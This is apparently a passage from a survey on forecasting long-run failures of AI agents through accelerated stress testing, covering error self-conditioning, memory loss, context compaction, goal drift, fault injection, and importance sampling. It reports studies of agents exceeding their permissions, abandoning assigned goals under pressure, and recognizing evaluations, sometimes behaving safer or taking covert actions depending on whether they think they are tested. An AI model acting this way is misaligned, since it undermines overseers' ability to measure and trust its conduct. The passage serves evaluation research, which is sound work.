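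Forecasts also depend on whether the share of errors in the context does the harm or their number. Measurements at turn 100 alone cannot tell, because 10% of 100 answers is always 10 errors. Suppose a model with a clean history has a 1% chance of error at each step, and 10 errors among 100 answers add five percentage points. There are two simple ways to extend this result to other lengths:

- If the share matters, the chance of error is 1% plus half the share. It settles at 2%, because a history with 2% errors then produces new errors at the same rate.
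- If the number matters, every error permanently adds half a percentage point. The average chance of error grows exponentially, to 1.6% by step 100 and about 12% by step 500.

The two versions differ by about 0.3 percentage points at step 100 of an ordinary run, but by step 500 one produces six times as many errors as the other.

An agent with tools leaves its mistakes in the outside world as well as in its context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had saved a wrong value, edited the history, and had another model continue. They then measured how many of the next few values the new model got right. When they left the error in the history and added a note with the correct value, the model scored 66%, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. When they rewrote the history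 to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong saved value in place, the score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. Removing the visible error from the context made the result worse, so the number of errors in the context cannot be the only thing that determines how well an agent performs.

Errors can even precede better performance. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or they may already have been good at handling that type of error, which would produce the same figures.

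### Memory that loses or confuses facts

Many agents store notes between sessions. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, that separates four ways this memory can fail. Compression loses details when the system summarizes or rewrites its notes. Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still stored. Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent still gives the old version. Maintenance failures follow an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its memory.

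The main tests cover 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, in six settings such as research, personal planning and software work. A program generates the sessions and plants facts, revisions and similar-looking entries in them, so the correct answer to every question is known. The agent answers questions at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. To measure maintenance, Zhu and colleagues replace the model at session 30 and compare the result with a matching run that keeps the original model.

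The table shows four of the ten memory systems. Each cell gives the percentage loss for the older model, GPT-4o mini, and then for GPT-6 Luna. A negative loss means that the agent kept more facts after the replacement than without it.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full history) | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
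| Self-managed notes | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| Consolidating (rewrites its notes) | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |
| SimpleMem (stores extracted facts) | 8 / 0 | 29 / 11 | 43 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

A newer model helps greatly when it writes its own memory, as with self-managed notes, but hardly at all when a search engine selects what it sees. It can also do worse, as with the consolidating memory, where Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts by session 50 and the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. An engineer who knew one model's loss could not have predicted whether the next model would lose more or less.

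AgingBench can also show where a failure happened, much as engineers open failed chips. The agent answers first with its own search of its memory, then with a perfect search of that memory, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose it gets 50%, 70% and 95% right. The agent's search then accounts for 20 points of error, the writing of the memory for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 5.

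One of these failures resembles the memory leak. Naive RAG passes a limited number of search results to the model, and every time a fact changes, the history gains another version of it. In runs of up to 200 sessions, accuracy fell once there were more versions than the search returned. If a search returns ten passages, accuracy should start to fall after roughly 50 sessions for a fact that changes every five sessions, and after about ten for one that changes every session. These estimates are approximate because unrelated entries also take up some of the results, but they follow from a known limit in the software and depend little on the model.

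These tests measure what an agent can recall. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) examines how losing information affects what an agent does. When a context is nearly full, the software often compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. Chen found that agents reliably obeyed standing instructions while these were visible, but that compaction often dropped them because the summary focused on the current task. Violations increased 8.3 times as much for an organization's own policies as for basic safety rules, which models are likely to follow without a reminder. Exempting the instructions from summarization took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although Chen also reports cases where this remedy fails.

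The number of compactions is the natural measure of exposure to this failure, and an evaluator can inspect each summary to see whether the instruction is still there. That makes this the best-understood way a long run can change an agent's conduct. The hazard rate may still vary. It would fall, for example, if an instruction that survives the first summary has a prominent place in it and is therefore more likely to survive later ones.

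### Drift that settles

A leak continues until the server fails, but an agent's drift might stop at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does. They measured how far a model's predictions were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that saw the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. They describe its change from one turn to the next as

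D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to shrink when it is above D* = −a/b and grow when it is below. Dongre and colleagues call D* an equilibrium. Each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b, so the distance halves every turn when b = −0.5.

Dongre and colleagues ran two tests. In one, models rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user increasingly asked for a casual style. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. Divergence fluctuated without rising steadily. In the rewriting test, its fitted equilibrium was 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.8 for the 70B version. Reminding the models of their goal at two points reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well they kept to their goals from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out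 of 5.

The fitted equations are weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back. If divergence at each turn were drawn independently around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. The fitted values without reminders were close to that, at −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 70B. With reminders, Llama 8B had a b of −2.44, which would multiply each deviation by −1.44 and make the swings grow indefinitely. Eight turns also give only seven changes, and in a series that short even a random walk will nearly always produce a negative b. The reminders did not always lower the equilibrium either. Llama 70B's rose from 14.8 to 15.7 in the rewriting test.

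The data are evidence against rapid, steady growth over the first ten turns. They don't rule out a slow rise over 1,000 turns or a sudden change when the software compacts the context.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something similar in 20-turn debates between two copies of the same model. The conversations began alike but moved towards styles and content that differed between models, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The paper's separation score is less convincing because it treats values above 1 as a sign that a model's end points are separate from those of the nearest other model. Two identical sets of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The debates also cannot show whether the conversations would have stayed where they were at turn 20.

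If drift does settle, late failures need an explanation other than wear. Suppose divergence follows a bell curve around its equilibrium, independently at each turn, and the agent breaks an instruction whenever divergence is more than three standard deviations above average. The chance of a violation is about 0.13% per turn, but the chance of at least one in 1,000 turns is 74%. Because the hazard is constant, many short runs that start after the settling period would measure it well. Raising the stress until average divergence doubled would not reproduce a later stage of an ordinary run, because average divergence never reaches that level in an ordinary run.

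### Looking for a gauge inside the model

A degradation test needs a quantity that changes before the failure. Several groups have tracked models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) through conversations.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in these numbers that separates a model's usual manner as a helpful assistant from other characters it can play. They tracked three open models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Distance from the usual position correlated with more harmful answers to a later request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far along this direction,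 harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them fell by nearly 60%, which suggests that a model's position along it affects the model's behavior.

However, the movement showed little sign of accumulating. If each message pushed the model further from its current position, the message should predict the change in position. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in the change. The model mostly responded to what the user had just written, and the drift over a conversation came largely from the user's messages becoming more emotional or philosophical. An agent that reads program output all day may receive no such messages.

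A measurement of a model's internal state must also keep the same meaning throughout a run. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3's internal representations that separated true from false answers. After a role-played conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, the direction reversed for questions on that topic, so false answers looked true. It still worked for general science questions. When the model played both sides of an argument, the measurement switched back and forth with the role. An evaluator who calibrated such a measurement on short conversations could therefore misread it later in a run. The change also differs from mechanical wear, such as that of a seal, because it can reverse within a turn.

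*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply a model's internal state changed direction between turns and whether its changes were spreading out or narrowing. Across three models and four tasks, these measures distinguished successful episodes from unsuccessful ones before the episodes ended. Using them to decide when to intervene raised success on a customer-service benchmark from 24.1% to 39.6%. The measures are useful as a warning that a run is going wrong. To forecast failures at step 5,000 from a 500-step run, an evaluator would also need to know how fast the measures change and at what level the agent fails.

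### How far the comparison with physical wear goes

The table compares these processes with the two that engineers understand best.

| Process | What builds up | Failure | Basis for predicting a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing of motor insulation | Chemical damage | Short circuit | Arrhenius law and long experience |
| Memory leak | Memory in use | No free memory | Free memory divided by leak rate |
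| Filling of the context | Tokens | Limit reached | Free space divided by tokens per step |
| Outdated facts in a search | Old versions | Current version missing from results | Number of versions compared with number of results |
| Self-conditioning | Errors in the context | Another error | None known |
| Compaction | Summaries of summaries | Instruction lost | None known |
| Change of goals or conduct | Unknown | Goal abandoned or rule broken | None known |

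The processes that can be usefully predicted are all in the software around the model, where an evaluator can count what accumulates and read the limit from the settings. For changes in goals or conduct, nobody has identified a state variable, meaning a quantity whose present value is enough to predict what happens next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), for example, measures drift after it has happened, by scoring how far an agent's actions over the final 10 steps depart from the assigned goal.

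Several processes may act at once, and some counteract others. Deleting old text removes the errors that encourage new ones, and Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced self-conditioning. But it can also remove the agent's instructions, as in Chen's experiments, or the record of its work, as in Mittal's. Zhao found that irrelevant list entries caused errors even in a short prompt. Shrinking the context would therefore speed up some failures and slow down others, so no single acceleration factor could apply to all of them.

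Agents meet the engineers' practical conditions for extrapolating from a test to normal use more easily than the theoretical ones. Evaluators can test at several levels of stress, including the normal level, and can compare a forecast with full-length runs within weeks. They can check that a memory failure in the test has the same cause as one in service by replacing parts of the memory system, as Zhu and colleagues do. They cannot check this for an abandoned goal, because its cause is unknown. They also lack a law relating stress to the speed of drift, and their forecasts would often fail a sensitivity analysis. In the self-conditioning example, two reasonable assumptions gave error rates of 2% and 12% at step 500, and current evidence does not exclude either.

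### Could an empirical law be enough?

Engineers sometimes extrapolate without a full theory, as they do with the inverse power law for voltage. If one formula described how agents fail across many models and tasks, and kept predicting new cases correctly, evaluators could reasonably use it before anyone could explain it. The growth in the time horizons METR measures shows that simple regularities can hold across many models, although it describes differences between successive models, not what happens late in a run.

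The formula's constants could differ between models. When engineers test a new material, they keep the Arrhenius law but measure the activation energy again. An evaluator could likewise measure a new model's constants in short runs, as long as the same formula still related short runs to long ones.

Some of an agent's behaviour is regular enough that a formula could plausibly predict it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their permissions. Over four repetitions of the same tasks, the standard deviation of each model's rate was below 0.02. Tasks that produced a violation at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of repetitions. A model's rate on a fixed set of tasks is therefore stable, but because the repetitions did not make the tasks longer, these results don't show whether the rate would change on longer ones.

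The best-known candidate is the geometric law that Mittal fitted, which has one constant, the reliability per step. Among the open models, this constant correlated only weakly with the logarithm of model size (0.36), which accounted for about 13% of the variation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent errors at each step a useful starting assumption and not a confirmed law. According to the survey, agents tend either to do well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the bad runs.

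Models also differ in when they fail. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, some models had a nearly flat hazard, others failed mostly at the start, and a third group was also vulnerable late in the episode. Re-measuring one constant is therefore not enough to adapt a flat hazard curve to a model whose hazard rises at the end. Test conditions also affect models differently. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that stating the goal more explicitly helped some model families resist drift but did little for others, so a factor measured on one family might be wrong for another.

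New models arrive faster than experience of this kind can build up. In the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an evaluator could have completed six 11-day runs one after another, or many more in parallel, but could not have collected anything like the decades of service behind the law for motor insulation. A new model can also change the degradation process. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, and a newer model cut the loss from self-managed notes from 76% to 9%. Records from older models would then describe a failure that no longer matters, and the new model might fail in a way that is not in those records.

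Researchers could still come to trust an empirical law if it correctly predicted the failures of a new model. They would fit the law to several models, publish a forecast for a model that had not yet come out, measure that model's constants in short runs, and then compare the forecast with the model's failures in full-length runs. Because full-length runs last days or weeks, researchers could repeat the test for every major release.

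## Stressors that might bring on long-run failures sooner, and how to test whether they distort them

Forecasting long-run failures from short, stressed runs requires a stressor that, when increased, brings on the same failures sooner without changing their causes. Researchers have tried several candidates on language models, mostly to find weaknesses, and their results show how hard it is to meet both conditions.

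### Three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguished three kinds of acceleration. Use-rate acceleration, as with the washing-machine bearing, means using the system more than normal, such as driving a self-driving car 200 miles a day instead of 20. Input-data acceleration gives the system harder inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for a face-recognition program. Environment acceleration runs the system in conditions its training data did not cover. They doubted that engineers could speed up ageing, because software usually does not age. Servers that leak memory and agents whose notes keep growing are exceptions. They said the key remaining step was to model the acceleration factor, which links test results to normal use.

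Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extended the scheme to agents. Their accelerated conditions include web pages that contain traps, corrupted memory, tools the agent has no permission to use, and faults that make a component crash, leave something out or return a wrong value. They recommend concentrating tests on the most dangerous conditions, because random testing may seldom reach them. They aim to learn how an agent degrades and whether its safeguards detect, contain and recover from failures.

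Those are the aims of a qualitative test. Pan and colleagues do not estimate an acceleration factor for any agent, and their laboratory example of accelerated testing is an image classifier, with no tools or memory, attacked with distorted pictures. They say researchers must confirm in the field the mechanisms they find in simulated tasks before using them to estimate failure rates. They also point out that nobody has a collection of field records that relates agents' failures to their exposure.

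Use-rate acceleration, such as removing idle time, is the safest of the three because it need not make the work harder. Packing many turns into one goes further and changes the run. In Mittal's experiments, models that received all their operations in a single prompt succeeded less often, at every task length, than models that received one per turn. A single-turn test also gives a model only one chance to produce a reply that the software cannot read as a valid action. Such replies occurred in 21% of all runs, and more often in longer ones.

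### Pressure from a competing goal

In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 steps, news articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agent towards an opposing goal, such as profit. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

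When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

An evaluator could not easily use this pressure the way engineers use temperature, because it has no scale. Emails that appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful caused more drift than blunt demands, so stronger wording did not amount to a higher level of stress. The pressure also changed in response to the agent. Once an agent began to invest against its goal, the simulation sent it articles praising the new strategy, whereas an oven stays at the same temperature when the insulation being tested in it begins to fail. Arike and colleagues add that real agents are unlikely to face such explicit and persistent pressure.

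A second experiment came closer to what happens in long runs. Agents first pursued profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 steps, then had to return to their real goal of cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the less well they returned to the real goal, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents often failed by inaction, keeping high-emission shares they should have sold. The test with pressure alone scored only how agents invested their available budget, so it could not have revealed this failure.

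### Padding the context and planting a history

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the instructions and the agent's next decision, and it also gives the agent more examples of its old behaviour to copy. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, then applied the hostile messages as before. Drift grew only slightly with the amount of padding and was much lower than after a real temporary phase, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old shares. An evaluator who used padding to imitate a long history would have missed most of the problem. Padding can cause other kinds of failure, such as the arithmetic errors that Zhao's longer lists produced.

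Another version replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings and left the user's messages unchanged. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, which Arike and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns in their context. But an agent that copies random strings cannot call its trading tools, and the scoring gives that failure the same maximum drift score as deliberately buying the wrong shares.

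*Inherited Goal Drift* planted a history that arose more naturally. Over 30 steps of hostile messages, every model tested except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then gave the other models the record of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned first, it usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to their instructions.

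The planted history brought on a failure within 10 steps that the same models had avoided for 30. This may not be acceleration, because there is no sign that these models would ever have produced such a history themselves. When Linux developers started a clock just short of its limit, they chose a value that every machine would eventually reach. But a history borrowed from a weaker model may put the stronger one in a state it would never reach on its own, however long it ran. The same objection applies to the artificial errors in the studies of self-conditioning.

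The result is directly relevant when one model takes over another's unfinished work, because an inherited history is then part of normal use. An evaluator could estimate how often these handovers cause drift by sampling real ones. The experiment used only one inherited history, so it cannot be used to estimate that rate.

### Injected faults

AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, intercepts a language model's replies before they reach the rest of the agent and damages them. It can replace a reply with a server error, cut it to 30% of its length or garble a tool call inside it, while the tools keep working. On a set of programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, which writes programs in fixed stages, by an average of 49 percentage points. EvoMAC, which revises its programs repeatedly, lost 18 points.

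Those averages cover several schedules, from one damaged reply to damage on every call. When every call was faulty, even the robust systems collapsed and the gap between designs disappeared. A test at that extreme would not show which design copes best with an occasional fault.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected faults into agents' tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool servers. They then ran 25 tasks with two models and three kinds of agent software. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

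The mix of faults matches how often people reported each kind, not how often tools fail in operation, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call it a stress profile. People are more likely to report persistent faults, and 91.3% of the faults in the profile were permanent, meaning that once a fault began, it affected every later matching call. It is useful to test how an agent responds to a tool that stays broken, but breaking a tool at step 5 does not reproduce the effects of 1,000 steps of accumulated work.

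Temporary faults are a more promising stressor because they already occur in ordinary long runs. Suppose one call in 1,000 fails in normal use and one in 10 fails in the test. If each fault has the same chance of derailing the agent, regardless of what happened before it, failures from this cause will occur about 100 times sooner in the test. This speedup is as simple to calculate as the one for a memory leak.

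This gets more complicated if the agent needs time to recover from a fault. Suppose recovery takes 10 calls. The chance of another fault during those calls is then 1% in normal use but 65% in the test. Most failures in the test could therefore come from overlapping faults, which hardly ever happen in normal use. An evaluator can reduce this problem by spacing the faults further apart, but this lowers the acceleration factor.

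*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) used two tests that could be compared directly. One extended tasks beyond 50 steps without corrective feedback, and the other kept the rules the same but made the tools unreliable. If agents broke the same rules for the same reasons in both tests, that would be some evidence that tool faults can stand in for task length.

### Users who push back

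In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied the statistics of accelerated life testing to conversations with a persistent user. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then responded with up to eight one-line challenges. The user asked whether the model was sure in some challenges, claimed expert knowledge in others, and proposed a particular wrong answer in two of the eight. A conversation counted as failed at the model's first wrong answer, and as censored if the model was still right after the eighth challenge. The data covered 36,951 turns.

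Li and colleagues wanted to know how changes in the user's messages affected survival. A program converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The abrupt shift at a turn is

1 − cos(angle between the vectors of this message and the previous one)

and the cumulative shift is the running total of these values. (The paper calls both quantities drift, but they describe the user's messages, not the model's behaviour.)

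They then fitted an accelerated-failure-time regression:

log T = θ · Z + σ × ε

T is the turn of the first wrong answer. Z lists features of the conversation, such as the two kinds of shift, the subject, the difficulty and the model, and θ contains each feature's weight. The random term ε, scaled by σ, covers everything else. Because the equation is for log T, raising a feature by one unit multiplies survival time by exp(θ). Li and colleagues call this multiplier an acceleration factor. It is the inverse of the engineers' factor, so a multiplier of 0.15 means failing about 6.7 times sooner.

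The multiplier for abrupt shifts was about 0.15 for GPT-4o. For cumulative shifts, it ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 across the models, meaning conversations with a larger cumulative shift lasted longer. Li and colleagues conclude that sudden jumps destabilize a model, while gradual change gives it a chance to adapt.

If they are right, speeding up a slow change would alter its effect. Suppose that a user's messages shift by a total of 1.0 over 50 turns, or 0.02 per turn. An evaluator who fits the same total shift into five turns raises it to 0.2 per turn, ten times as much. The short conversation could then fail because of an abrupt shift that the long one never contains, and no single factor could convert the short conversation's result into the long one's.

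The evidence that gradual change protects a model is weak, however. A running total grows with every turn, so a conversation that lasts eight turns will usually have a higher total than one that fails at the second. If the totals in the regression stop at the failure, long survival causes a high total rather than the reverse. The regression's small errors are a hint of this. At the eighth turn, its average squared error was only 0.027, and a version with a lognormal distribution had an error of 0.000. Such accuracy is implausible for a real forecast but would make sense if the inputs partly revealed how long each conversation lasted.

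Li and colleagues also fitted a model of the hazard at each turn, which compares conversations that have reached the same point. In this model too, a larger cumulative shift went with a lower risk. But conversations that have survived several large jumps may be about easier questions, just as the units left after a burn-in are the strong ones. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with what they report elsewhere, where they describe the quarter of conversations with the largest cumulative shift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns against more than 7.8 for the low-risk group.

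The harm from abrupt shifts may also have a simpler explanation. All the challenges came from eight templates, so the size of a shift depended largely on which template followed which. A large shift may just have meant that a more persuasive challenge came next, such as one that proposed a wrong answer.

Given these doubts, a regression of this kind does not supply an acceleration factor for testing, even when it fits well. It describes how survival time varied with features of the conversations. In a temperature test, by contrast, engineers set each unit's temperature, keep everything else the same, and know the temperature in normal use. In this study the user challenged the model in every conversation, so there was no normal condition to convert to. Even if abrupt shifts were proven to have an effect, we would learn only how soon a model gives way under eight challenges, not how long an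 agent keeps to its instructions when nobody is challenging it.

The regression is still useful as a warning system. In the test data, it raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76% of failing conversations, typically two turns ahead, but it also raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that did not fail.

### When an agent recognizes a test

Insulation ages the same way in an oven as in an equally hot motor, but a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and extreme conditions may be such a sign.

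*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model in each of the three closed families did best. These figures measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The paper also cites 2025 findings on unprompted recognition. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs, and Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

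Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found little effect in open reasoning models, and another by Aranguri and Bloom that found recognizing a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

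Agents recognizing that they are being tested would distort an accelerated test most if it happened more often as stress rose. Suppose an agent that suspects nothing breaks a rule in 1% of runs at normal stress, 4% at twice that stress and 16% at four times. Suppose it also suspects a test in 40% of runs at the middle level and 80% at the highest, and never breaks the rule in those runs. The evaluator will then see failure rates of 2.4% and 3.2% at the two raised levels. Extending that trend to normal stress, assuming the same ratio for each doubling, gives 1.8%, almost twice the true rate. The forecast could also be too low, because a model that decides a simulation isn't real may take more risks, which would inflate the failure rate at high stress and make the trend too steep.

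More realistic test environments may not stop agents from recognising a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some high-stakes tasks can reveal a test by themselves, because nobody yet uses models for them. An extreme stressor that almost never occurs in service is also evidence of a test. An evaluator can record how often an agent mentions testing at each stress level and leave out levels where such mentions become more common, but this detects only what the agent writes down. In an experiment described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer without their mentioning a test.

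### How to validate a stressor

To see what a convincing validation would involve, suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent breaks its instructions in runs of 2,000 steps. The agent occasionally opens an outdated document that contradicts those instructions. The evaluator chooses this as the stressor because it already happens in normal use and is easy to count.

The evaluator tests 400 runs of up to 500 steps at each of three raised levels, and later 400 full-length runs at the normal level:

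| Outdated documents | Length of run | Failures after an outdated document | Failures from a lost instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times normal | 500 steps | 202 | 2 | 204 |
| 8 times normal | 500 steps | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| 4 times normal | 500 steps | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Normal | 2,000 steps | 8 | 32 | 40 |

At first the evaluator looks only at the totals. At each raised level, the failure times fit a Weibull distribution with a shape of about 1.5. The scale is 625 steps at the highest level, 1,250 at the next and 2,500 at the lowest, so it doubles each time the number of documents halves. Extrapolating this pattern to normal use gives a scale of 10,000 steps, so 8.6% of full-length runs, or about 34 of 400, should fail.

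Before starting the full-length runs, the evaluator writes down this forecast and the range of results that would count as agreement. Otherwise the evaluator could easily drop a stress level or switch to another law after seeing the results. The range has to be wide, about 17 to 66 failures, because chance affects both the forecast and the check.

The full-length runs produce 40 failures, so the forecast passes. Their Weibull shape is about 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.5. The interval includes 1.5, so the check for equal shapes passes too.

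But the failures in normal use mostly had a different cause from those under stress. In 32 of the 40, the agent had lost an instruction when the software summarized its context. That caused only 6 of the 327 failures under stress. The stressed runs imply about 31 failures from outdated documents in normal use, but only 8 occurred. The forecast was too high for outdated documents and far too low for lost instructions, and the two errors cancelled. If the software summarized the context less often, the total would fall and the forecast would be far too high.

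The evaluator might find that a single outdated document seldom misleads the agent, while several that agree with each other often do. Adding more outdated documents would then have created a situation that rarely occurs in normal use. More outdated documents also do not cause more summaries, so this stressor could not make the agent lose instructions in summaries any sooner. Whoever sorts the failures by cause should not know which runs were under stress, since knowing could influence the sorting.

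A stressor can change the kind of failure that occurs. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait to the end for a larger one. Among agents that gave in in the first few steps, 42.6% explained it as an impulse. Among those that gave in near the end, only 16.0% did, and the most common explanation was a weighing of costs and benefits. Telling agents to act as a child raised the share of impulsive explanations to 53.8%. A test that used this role to bring on failures sooner would therefore mostly produce failures that resemble early ones.

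The mix of failures can change even when the failure rate does not. Letting agents see what others were doing barely changed how many gave in, but the share who blamed fatigue was 7.7%, compared with 13.4% among isolated agents. These are the agents' own explanations and may not be the real causes. An evaluator would do better to classify failures by what the agent did, or to change one part of the agent at a time and see which change prevents the failure.

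Validation requires full-length runs, which in the example take up to 800,000 steps, more than the three stressed groups combined. An evaluator who needed the failure rate only once would do better to measure it directly, without the stressed runs. The extra work is worthwhile only if the same law later works for other tasks or models, and each new use would need at least a small check.

### What these stressors can be used for now

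No stressor discussed here has passed such a test, so for now padding, planted histories, pressure from competing goals and hostile users can serve only as qualitative tests.

Temporary tool faults are the best candidate for a quantitative test, because evaluators can count them in ordinary runs and raise their rate in small steps. The result would still apply only to failures that tool faults cause. An operator could start by recording how often each tool fails in service, the figure missing from the profile by Iannillo and colleagues.

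## Importance sampling in the testing of automated vehicles

Testers of automated vehicles can use importance sampling to estimate how often failures happen in normal use. They draw test cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweight the results to match real traffic, so they don't need an acceleration factor.

### Why test-driving takes too long

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe. By the 3/T rule from soak testing, with T in miles instead of hours, they would need about 275 million miles for 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour, day and night. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would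 take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

Simulated driving is faster and endangers nobody. But if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare in it as on the road.

### How the estimator works

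Let x be a test case, such as the speed and distance at which another car cuts in. Its probability is p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the automated car crashes in that case and 0 if it does not. The probability of a crash in real traffic is then

P = Σ p(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The second sum equals the first because it only multiplies and divides by q(x). But it is an average over cases drawn from q, so testers can estimate it by drawing n cases from q and calculating

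estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio. For continuous quantities such as distance, p and q are probability densities and the sums over x become integrals.

Suppose that one lane change in 1,000 is a close cut-in, and that the car crashes in 2% of close cut-ins and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 0.00002 per lane change, so 10,000 ordinary lane changes would probably produce no crash. If half of the test cases are close cut-ins instead, 10,000 tests will include about 5,000 close cut-ins and produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true probability.

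The estimator is unbiased (its average over many repetitions of the whole test is the true value) as long as q(x) is above zero for every case that can occur in real traffic and cause a crash. If q leaves out such a case, the estimate will be too low on average.

### A worked example

Suppose X has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a failure occurs when X exceeds 20. The probability of failure is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With plain sampling, a tester needs about 100 failures, and therefore about 5 × 10¹⁰ draws, to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its true value.

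The tester could instead draw from an exponential distribution with mean 20, in which 37% of values exceed 20. The weight of a draw is

w(x) = exp(−x) / [(1/20) × exp(−x/20)] = 20 × exp(−0.95x)

A draw of 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a draw of 25 has less than a hundredth of that weight because values near 25 are much rarer in the real distribution.

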